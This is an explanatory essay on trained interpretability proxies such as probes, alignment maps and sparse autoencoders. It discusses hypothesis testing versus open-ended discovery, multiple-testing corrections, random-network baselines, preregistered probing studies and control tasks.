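# Hypothesis testing and open-ended discovery with trained interpretability proxies

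## What are trained interpretability proxies, and how does testing differ from discovering?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. It is needed because engineers design only the training procedure, which then sets the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, that developers do not need to understand these methods and almost never do.

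Much of the field therefore relies on trained interpretability proxies, which are simpler models that researchers fit to the inner workings of the network and then read as an account of them. Researchers use proxies to test mechanisms that someone has already proposed and to search for new ones. They disagree about whether both uses deserve the same trust, and that disagreement depends a good deal on how the proxies work.

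Trained interpretability proxies all start from activations. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. These numbers are the activations. In a language model, the software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer then holds one list per token. A list with $D$ entries, often several thousand, is a vector $\mathbf{x}$ in $D$-dimensional space. Each entry is the output of one neuron, and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaning in combinations of entries and train other models to find those combinations.

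### Probes, alignment maps and dictionaries

Take a network that adds two-digit numbers, and suppose a researcher suspects that it works as schoolchildren do: add the units, carry a one if they come to ten or more, then add the tens. A *probe* is a classifier or regressor that predicts a named property from activations, and the property here is whether the sum involves a carry. The researcher runs a few thousand sums through the network, records the vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer for each, and attaches a label $y$, which is 1 for sums with a carry and 0 for the rest. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, computes

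$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of $D$ weights, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$ is the weighted total of the activations, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as the probability of a carry. Training picks the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that minimise the average error over $N$ labelled sums,

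$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\,\big],$$

where $y_n$ and $p_n$ are the label and the predicted probability for sum number $n$. The loss is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. The researcher then measures accuracy on sums that the training did not include.

A person, or a program that a person wrote, has to supply the labels, so somebody must have the concept in mind before the work begins. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks of this sort, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. The classifiers took as input the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google, at the last token of each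 text.

An *alignment map* requires more from the researcher, who must supply a whole candidate algorithm with its internal variables. The schoolbook method of addition has such a variable, the carry, which is either 0 or 1. An alignment map is a learned invertible transformation that re-expresses the network's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to the carry. The evidence comes from *interventions*, in which a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and observes the output. In an *interchange intervention*, the replacement value comes from a run on another input. Suppose the network is adding 23 + 14, which has no carry, and the researcher inserts the carry coordinates from a run on 28 + 35, which has one. Because the map is invertible, the altered coordinates can be translated back into ordinary activations and the network can finish its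 run. If it follows the schoolbook algorithm, its answer should now be 47 instead of 37. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Researchers fit the map to make IIA high, and how much a high IIA then proves is a separate question.

A *dictionary* needs neither labels nor an algorithm. It is a large set of directions in activation space, a few of which combine to reconstruct each activation vector, and researchers usually learn it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that copies its input through a bottleneck of a peculiar kind. In the formulation that Peng and colleagues give, an encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a code $\mathbf{z}$ with $M$ entries, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

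$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $M \times D$ table of learned weights and $W_{\text{dec}}$ a $D \times M$ one; $\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, with $K$ far smaller than $M$, and ReLU replaces any negative number by zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2$. An older variant leaves out TopK and adds a penalty to the loss:

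$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1.$$

The term $\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more entries to zero. Here $M$ can exceed $D$, whereas an ordinary autoencoder used for compression has a code much shorter than its input. The bottleneck here is the small number of entries that can be active at once. This design is based on the assumption that each sentence involves only a few of the many concepts in a large body of text, so a code with few active entries will tend to give each concept its own entry.

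Each entry of the code, together with its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a *latent*. Many papers, including Peng and colleagues', call it a feature, but that word is better kept for a quantity that the network itself represents. A latent may correspond to a feature, mix several, pick up part of one, or match nothing that the network uses. Using the same word for both would assume a correspondence that has to be tested experimentally.

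Training also doesn't name the latents. To learn what a latent stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they share, or ask a language model to do so. Peng and colleagues list examples from Lindsey and colleagues' work on general text, including one latent associated with two-digit numbers between 10 and 20 and another with the Byzantine Empire. Researchers can score such a description by having a language model mark which texts fit it and comparing the marks with the latent's values. Human concepts therefore enter the dictionary only after training, when researchers or language models describe its latents, although people also choose $M$, $K$ or $\lambda$, and the training texts.

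Researchers can intervene on latents too. Peng and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models and could manipulate it to make the chatbot mention the bridge in every response.

### Testing and discovering

Statisticians distinguished testing from discovering long before interpretability researchers trained dictionaries. *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future* (Tukey, 1993) says that a truly confirmatory analysis requires data that the analyst collects, or mines from what already exists, after formulating the question clearly. Exploratory analysis has no such condition. John Tukey, who began the tradition of exploratory data analysis, wrote that it involves a willingness to notice some things that happened by chance along with things that will persist. He thought science needed both kinds of analysis,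 usually in sequence, since the question for a confirmatory study often comes from exploring earlier data. He also thought that even a study planned around a single question should include a parallel exploratory analysis to gather suggestions for the next experiment.

Behrens (1997), in *Principles and Procedures of Exploratory Data Analysis*, explained the difference between discovery and testing to psychologists using a comparison from Tukey, in which a detective gathers evidence and hunches and a court judges them. Behrens notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because a court may hear the same witness who gave the detective his idea, whereas a scientist must test a model on different data from the data that suggested it. Facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it, so their agreement with it is not evidence for it.

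Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin, whom the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022), describe both confirmatory and exploratory analysis as hypothesis testing: confirmatory tests are planned and use hypotheses formed before the data, while exploratory tests are unplanned and use hypotheses formed after. Gelman (2025), in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, objects to the opposition itself because a graph and a p-value are both ways of checking a model. He seems right about the methods, since a graph can check a model as well as a formula can. But if the graph also suggests a new hypothesis, the data in it cannot independently test that hypothesis, so Tukey's point about order still holds.

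In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) advise researchers running machine learning experiments to decide at the start whether their project is confirmatory or exploratory. They say a confirmatory project needs a hypothesis specific enough to reject. An exploratory project has no fixed hypothesis and produces new questions, though it should still have a goal and a clearly defined setting.

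Philosophers of science draw a related distinction that does not depend on timing. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, contrasted how a thinker finds a theorem with how he presents it to a public, and introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification". His own version was complicated, but the most common reading today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, is that discovery means conceiving a theory and justification means assessing its support, and that the two need not happen in sequence. On this view, a hypothesis that occurred to someone while browsing a dictionary is not weaker because of its origin, but so far its only support is the observations that prompted it.

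For trained proxies, *confirmatory use* means fitting or reading a proxy to check a hypothesis that the researcher stated before examining the data, and *exploratory use* means searching a proxy's output for concepts or mechanisms that she had not named. Even in confirmatory use, the proxy itself learns from data, a complication that Tukey's examples mostly lack. The researcher with the probe names the carry in advance, but training searches for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that do best. Stating the hypothesis first stops her from trying many concepts and then picking the one that happened to fit best, but it does not limit how flexibly the proxy can fit the concept she chose.

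Sharkey and colleagues distinguish concept-based interpretability, which proposes concepts and looks for network components that correspond to them, from reverse engineering, which takes the network apart and tries to work out what each component does. These approaches only partly match confirmatory and exploratory use, because reverse engineering as they describe it also includes a test. After decomposing the network and describing its parts, researchers validate the descriptions.

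The mathematics of a proxy doesn't show whether a researcher is using it to test a hypothesis or to discover one. Behrens argues that purpose, not computation, makes a technique exploratory. Even "confirmatory" factor analysis, a standard tool in psychology, becomes exploratory when the analyst tries several alternative models. The same is true of a dictionary. Suppose two researchers share one trained on the activations of the network that adds. The first writes down the schoolbook hypothesis before looking at any latent and derives two predictions from it. In a batch of sums she has not yet run, some latent should be active on those with a carry and inactive on the others. Forcing that latent to zero during 28 + 35 should change the answer from 63 to 53. If the predictions fail, the hypothesis may be wrong or the dictionary may have missed the feature, and she will need further work to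 tell which. The second researcher has no hypothesis. He ranks the latents by how strongly they respond to sums, reads the sums that activate each one most, and tries to describe what those sums have in common. He may find carries, but he may also find a regularity that no school teaches, and he would then need to test his description of it with new sums and interventions.

### Two senses of "unknown"

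People who call dictionaries tools for discovery can mean different things by it. Peng and colleagues define an unknown concept as one that the researcher could not have specified beforehand as the answer to her question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it. Sharkey and colleagues also have in mind the more ambitious goal of finding concepts that are new to everyone. Networks now predict the structure of proteins from their sequence, which people cannot do unaided, and such a network may represent something about proteins that no biologist has yet thought of.

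Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. People might do such sums with carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which works with waves instead of digits. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Fourier's mathematics is two centuries old, so the only new finding was that this network relied on it. The mechanism was unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense, but this kind of evidence doesn't show whether trained proxies can also reveal concepts for which people have no words. The usual way of reading a dictionary may even make such concepts harder to find, because a latent that stands for one would still receive a description in ordinary language.

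### Claims about data, representation and mechanism

Results from a proxy can also be claims about different things, namely data, representation or mechanism. When Peng and colleagues ask which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, the answer is a claim about *data*, in this case headlines and readers. They use the language model whose activations went into the dictionary only to generate candidate concepts. A claim about *representation* describes what the network's activations encode at some layer, such as whether a sum involves a carry. A claim about *mechanism* goes further and identifies the internal variables, and the causal relations among them, that produce the network's behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, borrow this idea from the life sciences, where explaining an organism means describing the organised activities of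 its functionally relevant components. They also recommend biologists' strategies for finding such components, including taking a system apart by function and manipulating it in experiments.

A position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), offers a way to keep these claims apart. It treats any explanation of a network as a surrogate model that answers questions about the network, and scores it by its expected error:

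$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

In this formula, $e$ is the explanation and $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest. The researcher draws a question $q$ from a chosen distribution $\mu$. The true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the answer that follows from the explanation is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures how much the two answers disagree. For a probe, the questions are observational: given the activations on this sum, with the network running undisturbed, what is the label? For an alignment map, the questions are about interchange interventions, and IIA is exactly $1 - L_\mu$ when $D$ is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. The reconstruction loss of an SAE, like the loss of a probe, involves no intervention.

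A probe that detects carries with high accuracy is evidence that the activations contain information about carries. Using the same accuracy as evidence that the network computes its answer by carrying draws a claim about mechanism from observational questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between measurement and claim as a distinct failure, separate from small samples or bad luck. The paper also exempts exploratory work from its framework, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption is reasonable for a list of candidate mechanisms, but it no longer applies once someone presents one of them as established.

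People can take several views on how far to trust trained proxies. One is that they are reliable mainly for testing mechanisms that people proposed beforehand. Another is that dictionaries, at least, are better at finding unknown concepts than at handling known ones. A third view treats search and testing as stages of a single inquiry, in which a discovery counts once new data and interventions have confirmed it. More sceptical researchers doubt both uses until the evidence rules out rival explanations that fit equally well. Pragmatists would judge a proxy by whether it helps people predict and control what a network does.

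## Why might a result be more trustworthy when the hypothesis comes first?

Few if any researchers seem to defend the strict confirmatory view that trained proxies are good only for checking mechanisms someone has already proposed. The closest published positions are less strict. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test findings against explicit rival explanations. They suggest borrowing remedies from other sciences, including preregistration, in which a researcher records the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, argues that false positives will dominate the results when people search a dictionary without statistical correction. Neither paper would rule out open-ended search, but their arguments support much of the stricter view, and the simplest is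 a counting argument.

### Counting lucky hits

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 16,384 latents and wants to know which of them are related to carrying, and suppose that in fact none is. She runs a batch of sums and computes a p-value for each latent, which is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if no real association exists. She keeps every latent with a p-value below 0.01. Each latent has a one in a hundred chance of passing by luck, so she should expect

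$$16{,}384 \times 0.01 \approx 164$$

false hits. If she then publishes the ten strongest, each with the sums that activate it most, the list will probably look convincing, and a reader who sees only ten latents has no way of knowing about the other 16,374.

If she had instead named one latent beforehand, perhaps because someone looking at other texts had described it as a carry latent, her total risk of a false hit would have been 1%.

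A researcher who has already searched can repair some of the damage. If she retests her 164 hits on fresh sums at the same threshold, about 1.6 will survive. That is a large improvement, although if the latents are independent of one another there is still a chance of about 81% that at least one false latent gets through both rounds. She could also use a Bonferroni threshold, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests:

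$$\frac{0.01}{16{,}384} \approx 6.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 6 in 10 million. This brings the chance of even one false hit back to 1%, but it makes real effects harder to detect. With an ordinary bell-shaped test statistic, a latent named in advance passes if its effect is 2.6 standard errors from zero, while a latent that has to pass the Bonferroni threshold needs 5.0. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a real effect needs nearly four times as many sums to have an even chance of passing. Naming the hypothesis first therefore also lets the researcher detect weaker effects with the data she has.

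The advantage of stating a hypothesis first depends on the researcher also fixing in advance every choice that could change the result. If she commits to testing for the carry but tries eight layers and reports the best one, she has run eight tests. If those tests are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false hit, her overall risk of a false hit is nearly 8%.

### What fresh data cannot remove

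The calculations so far concern associations that arise by luck, but a real association can also mislead, and it will appear in every new sample. For example, a latent might be active whenever either units digit is an 8 or a 9, and have nothing else to do with carrying. Among random sums, 83% of those that activate this latent involve a carry, compared with 23% of the rest, because large digits tend to add up to ten or more. The researcher could name this latent in advance, correct for multiple tests and replicate the result on a million new sums, and she would still be wrong to call it a carry latent. She needs to compare sums that share a large units digit but differ in whether they carry. The sums 28 + 35 and 28 + 31 both contain an 8, but only 28 + 35 has a carry, so a latent that tracks carries should respond differently to them. An intervention would also help.

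*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analyses of the time. The analyses identified brain regions that predicted emotional situations. The error was the one described in the counting argument. The standard analysis tested a great many regions and did not correct for the number of tests.

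The interpretability version that Méloux and colleagues built is harder to explain by luck alone. They replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. Several principal components of the activations (the directions in which they vary most) correlated with whether a review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success under cross-validation (training on part of the data and scoring on the rest).

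The correlations could be due to chance, like the salmon result, but success on sentences outside the training set is less likely to be. The probe probably succeeds because a random network still passes its input along in scrambled form, so a word like "awful" leaves a trace in the activations that the probe can learn to use. If so, testing on new reviews would give the same result. Stating the hypothesis first would not have helped either, since sentiment was the target from the start.

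As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many random copies of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$ be the score on random copy number $b$ out of $B$. The p-value is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The comparison used 20 copies, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A result could pass the conventional threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network beat all 20. Researchers can build the comparison in other ways, such as shuffling the labels or applying a random rotation to the activations, and each rules out a different uninteresting explanation.

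The test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments by different amounts. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The gap between them did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers remained significant. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The researchers kept the network's word embeddings (the vectors it assigns to words before any further processing) and randomised only the later computation. The embeddings already contained a good deal of geographic information, but the final layers of the trained network still beat this baseline. With only twenty copies, the negative result for sentiment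 is weak evidence that training added nothing. Still, the test seems to do its basic job, since some findings passed it and others did not.

Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call the correction of such artifacts "a very low bar". Beating a random network rules out only one bad explanation. They think the deeper problem is a lack of identifiability, meaning that the activations and interventions researchers can collect often fit several incompatible explanations equally well. As symptoms of this problem, they cite reports that random networks contain interpretable latents and align with proposed algorithms.

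They also point out that, without identifiability, the probability of finding a spurious explanation that fits the data rises with the size and complexity of the hypothesis space. This may be the best theoretical reason to put the hypothesis first, although they do not use it to argue against exploration. A researcher who commits to one mechanism has shrunk the space as far as she can. But if a rival she did not name would have fitted equally well, passing the test does not show that her mechanism is the right one. A flexible proxy also adds a large space of hypotheses, because each setting of its weights is a different claim about how the network encodes the concept.

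### Correcting for the search

The Bonferroni threshold is strict because it is meant to limit the chance of even one false hit. Someone who plans to follow up her discoveries can usually tolerate a few false hits if she knows roughly what share of the list they make up. The expected value of that share is called the false discovery rate, and Enkhbayar controls it among latents with a statistical method, Model-X knockoffs.

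The method generates a decoy for every latent. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real latents so closely that swapping a latent with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of all of them unchanged. The procedure never looks at the labels when it makes the decoys, so a decoy carries no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry. Enkhbayar then fits a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe, to latents and decoys together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each latent gets the score

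$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its decoy. A latent that matters should beat its decoy by a good margin, whereas one that doesn't matter is as likely to lose as to win. Write $V(t)$ for the number of latents that win by at least $t$ and $L(t)$ for the number that lose by at least $t$. $L(t)$ is then an estimate of how many of the winners are irrelevant. The procedure sets the threshold at the smallest $t$ for which the estimated share of false hits is no more than a chosen level $q$:

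$$\frac{1 + L(t)}{\max(1,\, V(t))} \le q.$$

Enkhbayar tried this on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and an existing dictionary of 32,768 latents for one layer. Estimating correlations among all the latents would have taken far more data, so the experiment included only the 512 with the highest average activation. With $q$ set at 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of them.

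The method clearly improves on picking latents by eye, but Enkhbayar draws stronger conclusions than the numbers support. The paper suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false discoveries, but the guarantee is for the average over many repetitions, and the share in any particular list may be higher. It also describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlation, but a latent can miss the threshold because its association is real but weak, or because another latent duplicates its information.

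The guarantee also assumes that the researcher knows how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar approximates them with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is an awkward fit for values that are never negative and often exactly zero. It is unclear how much this matters. Keeping only the most active latents leaves out rare ones, which might well include an unexpected concept. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for the sentences used in training, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

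As Enkhbayar acknowledges, knockoffs detect association, not causal importance, and the two can differ greatly. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied four pairs of language model and dictionary. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts, using methods that included one that controls the false discovery rate, and then measured interventions on 1,755 separate prompts. When setting a single latent to zero changed the output, a linear probe had correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the network's own gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in the activations, were right in 91% to 97%. The probe may have done poorly partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier in the text.

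Guo and colleagues also prove a more general point. Ordinary text shows how the output varies along the directions in which activations naturally vary. If an intervention pushes activations in another direction, those observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the researcher can assume more about how the network responds. The researchers illustrate this with an example chosen after the analysis, in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Correcting for multiple tests and holding out data made the associations more reliable but did not establish the mechanism.

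### Predictions that failed

Preregistration is still rare in interpretability, but two studies from 2026 each fixed a prediction in advance and then reported that it had failed. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, studied the geometry of activations in Gemma 2 2B, another of Google's open-weight models. Holonomy measures how much a direction changes when it is carried around a closed loop in a curved space. For example, an arrow carried around a large triangle on a globe, without being twisted, points in a new direction when it returns to its starting point. Richards predicted that this effect would be stronger in planes spanned by two active latents than in those spanned by one active and one inactive latent, on the theory that such geometric structure is concentrated where meaning is.

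The plan set a threshold of a 25% increase and defined the verdicts before Richards inspected the measurements. The data would corroborate the prediction if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above the threshold, and falsify it if the whole interval lay below. An interval that straddled the threshold would be inconclusive. Richards took 2,340 measurements at 390 points drawn from Wikipedia text and found about 26% *less* holonomy in the active planes. On a logarithmic scale the estimate was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149, entirely below the threshold of +0.223. Another prediction ranked three kinds of plane, with random planes lowest. The plan required Richards to leave it undecided because the random planes differed too much in size from the others for a fair comparison.

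Without the earlier public prediction, a researcher could easily have presented this reversal as a discovery that networks flatten the regions where meaning is concentrated. The record shows that Richards expected the opposite, which gives readers good reason to believe that the difference between the two kinds of plane did not come from a flexible analysis.

The cause of the difference is less certain. Richards had chosen the most strongly active pairs of latents, so the planes differed in activation strength as well as in meaning, and each control plane still contained one active latent. In a later check, a measure of distortion in the measuring procedure could account for about 40% of the variation in the gap. These problems were part of the frozen design, so preregistration did not remove them.

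In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model represents the options it does not choose. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it a description of a small maze of symbolic states and had it answer A or B. Each answer led down a separate branch to rewards. Sion trained a probe on the activations just before the answer.

The first plan was to have the probe predict the final state of the unchosen branch. An audit of 300 pilot mazes showed that this was always the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A probe that only found the smallest number would have passed, no matter how many new mazes were used. Before recording any activations, Sion replaced this target with the state two steps along the unchosen branch, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. The mazes came in pairs with the same best action but different unchosen branches. A pair counted as correct only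 if the probe was right on both mazes, so independent guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36 (0.028).

After naming the target, Sion still had many versions of the main probe to choose from. Sion fitted 408, covering 17 sets of activations, 2 probe sizes, 4 strengths of regularisation and 3 random seeds, and chose among them using development data. Sion then opened the locked test set once to evaluate the chosen version, so the earlier search could not have inflated the result. The probe scored 0.020 on the test set's 293 pairs, while a baseline that used simple features of the text and the network's own answer scored 0.195. The preregistered rule required the probe to beat four baselines, and it clearly beat only one.

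This probe does not do better than the simpler explanations, which answers the question in the protocol. Later diagnostics pointed to a problem with the probe itself, so the result does not show that the network fails to represent the unchosen branch. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed embedding of its arbitrary label, and with those embeddings it could not reliably identify even states that the prompt named. A better representation of the candidates raised accuracy to about 0.69 in exploratory work on the development data. That improvement was also ambiguous, because each maze had only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a method that identifies the chosen state can find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818.

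Sion then designed mazes in which elimination would not work. A criterion fixed in advance can still be wrong, and the original one for this experiment was. It counted a success rate above 0.25 as better than chance, which assumed that a probe's two answers within a pair are independent. In a simulation, a probe that had no relevant information but always gave opposite answers within a pair succeeded half the time, and every run counted as a discovery under this rule. Sion corrected the rule before recording activations.

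An improved probe that had passed its checks on other information reached an accuracy of 0.521 on the main question, where guessing would give 0.5 (p = 0.18). Sion treats this as a failure to detect something and does not claim that nothing is there. That seems right, given how much the earlier results had depended on the probe.

### Searching first and testing afterwards

People who favour exploration can accept that testing many hypotheses produces lucky hits and still deny that the order itself matters. They argue that a test is informative when its data played no part in choosing the hypothesis and its threshold allows for the number of hypotheses tested. A search can be followed by a test that meets both conditions. Suppose that 20 of the 16,384 latents are related to carrying, and that each test detects a real relation 80% of the time and gives a false positive 1% of the time. The first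 pass yields 16 real latents and about 164 false ones, so only 9% of the hits are real. A retest on fresh sums leaves about 13 real latents and 1.6 false ones, so nearly 90% of the remaining hits are real. A researcher who had named a single latent in advance would have learned only about that latent.

I find this reply largely convincing for networks, because new data are easy to produce. A psychologist who wants to replicate a finding must recruit more people, whereas a program can generate another million sums overnight. Searching first is therefore less of a drawback than in the fields where preregistration became popular. But a researcher who looks at the results, adjusts her probe and tests again on the same sums is back to searching, which is why Sion treated the locked test set as used up after one evaluation.

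According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, probing is most productive for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test with causal methods. This nearly reverses the confirmatory view, since the probe comes before the hypothesis and only the intervention comes after it. The survey also recommends comparing probes with control tasks, keeping them as simple as possible, and repeating the work with different random seeds and data splits.

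Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, ran a small search of this kind, ending with a frozen test. Shan obtained the directions by subtraction rather than with a trained proxy, but the procedure would suit one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, had to give the next, previous or mirror-image item in a series of sixteen, written as numbers, letters or binary strings. Shan subtracted the model's activations when it had to give the number after 3 from its activations when it had to give the number before 3. She then added this difference to the activations while the model was working out the letter after i. If the difference carries the operation, the answer should shift from j towards h.

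Shan tested 36 combinations of prompt wording, notation and operation. Five passed on the first set of inputs, which she also used to choose the layers. She opened a separate set only after that, and three combinations passed on it after correction for all 36. One combination passed on both sets, with a corrected p-value of 0.007. For that combination, the intervention closed about 55% of the gap between the two answers. Random changes of the same size closed almost none of it, but the difference for a wrong operation closed about 29%, so part of the effect is not specific to the operation.

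Four of the five initial successes failed to replicate, which illustrates why the second stage is necessary. The one that did replicate deserves more trust than any of the five did after the first stage, but the evidence still comes from only one model, one prompt wording and one researcher, whose record of what she fixed beforehand is private. A rerun in different software gave the same numbers on the same inputs, which checks the code but adds no independent data.

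The strict rule probably also excluded a real effect. One of the combinations that passed only on the second set used the same operations on the same numbers and letters as the winning combination, with a different prompt wording, and its corrected p-value was slightly lower. Shan left it out of the findings because it had not passed the first stage. It is now a hypothesis to test on new inputs.

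## Can a trained probe confirm a hypothesis?

High probe accuracy confirms only that a network's activations contain information about the probe's target. It doesn't confirm that the network uses that information, which is the hypothesis people usually care about. A probe can still look like the most straightforward confirmatory tool in interpretability, because the researcher names its target in advance.

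One claim can be true without the other because the input already determines the carry. If a layer preserves 28 and 35 in any form, a good enough probe can recover the carry from that layer by doing the addition itself, even if the network adds by a method without carries. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that when activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of them. In less extreme cases, the network does compute the carry, but its later layers ignore it.

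### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from a list of 45 tags. They then built a *control task* with the same inputs and the same 45 possible answers but no grammar. They drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "run" might get tag 17 in every sentence, whether it was a noun or a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

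$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

Three of their probes show why the second accuracy matters.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate than the others, at 97.3%, but it learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Low selectivity means the probe could have memorised the real task, though this doesn't prove that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of this capacity to memorise and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

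Selectivity can also change a study's conclusion. Judged by the accuracy of linear probes, ELMo's first layer seems to represent parts of speech slightly better than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech.

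Later researchers revised the method in several ways. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorising labels raises it. They reused data and one of the least selective probes from Hewitt and Liang, and argued that their measure doesn't depend on tuning the probe's settings the way selectivity does.

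*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method, which gets answers by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task with such labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The objection seems fair, because the control labels, though random, depend on word identity, which some representations make much easier to read than others.

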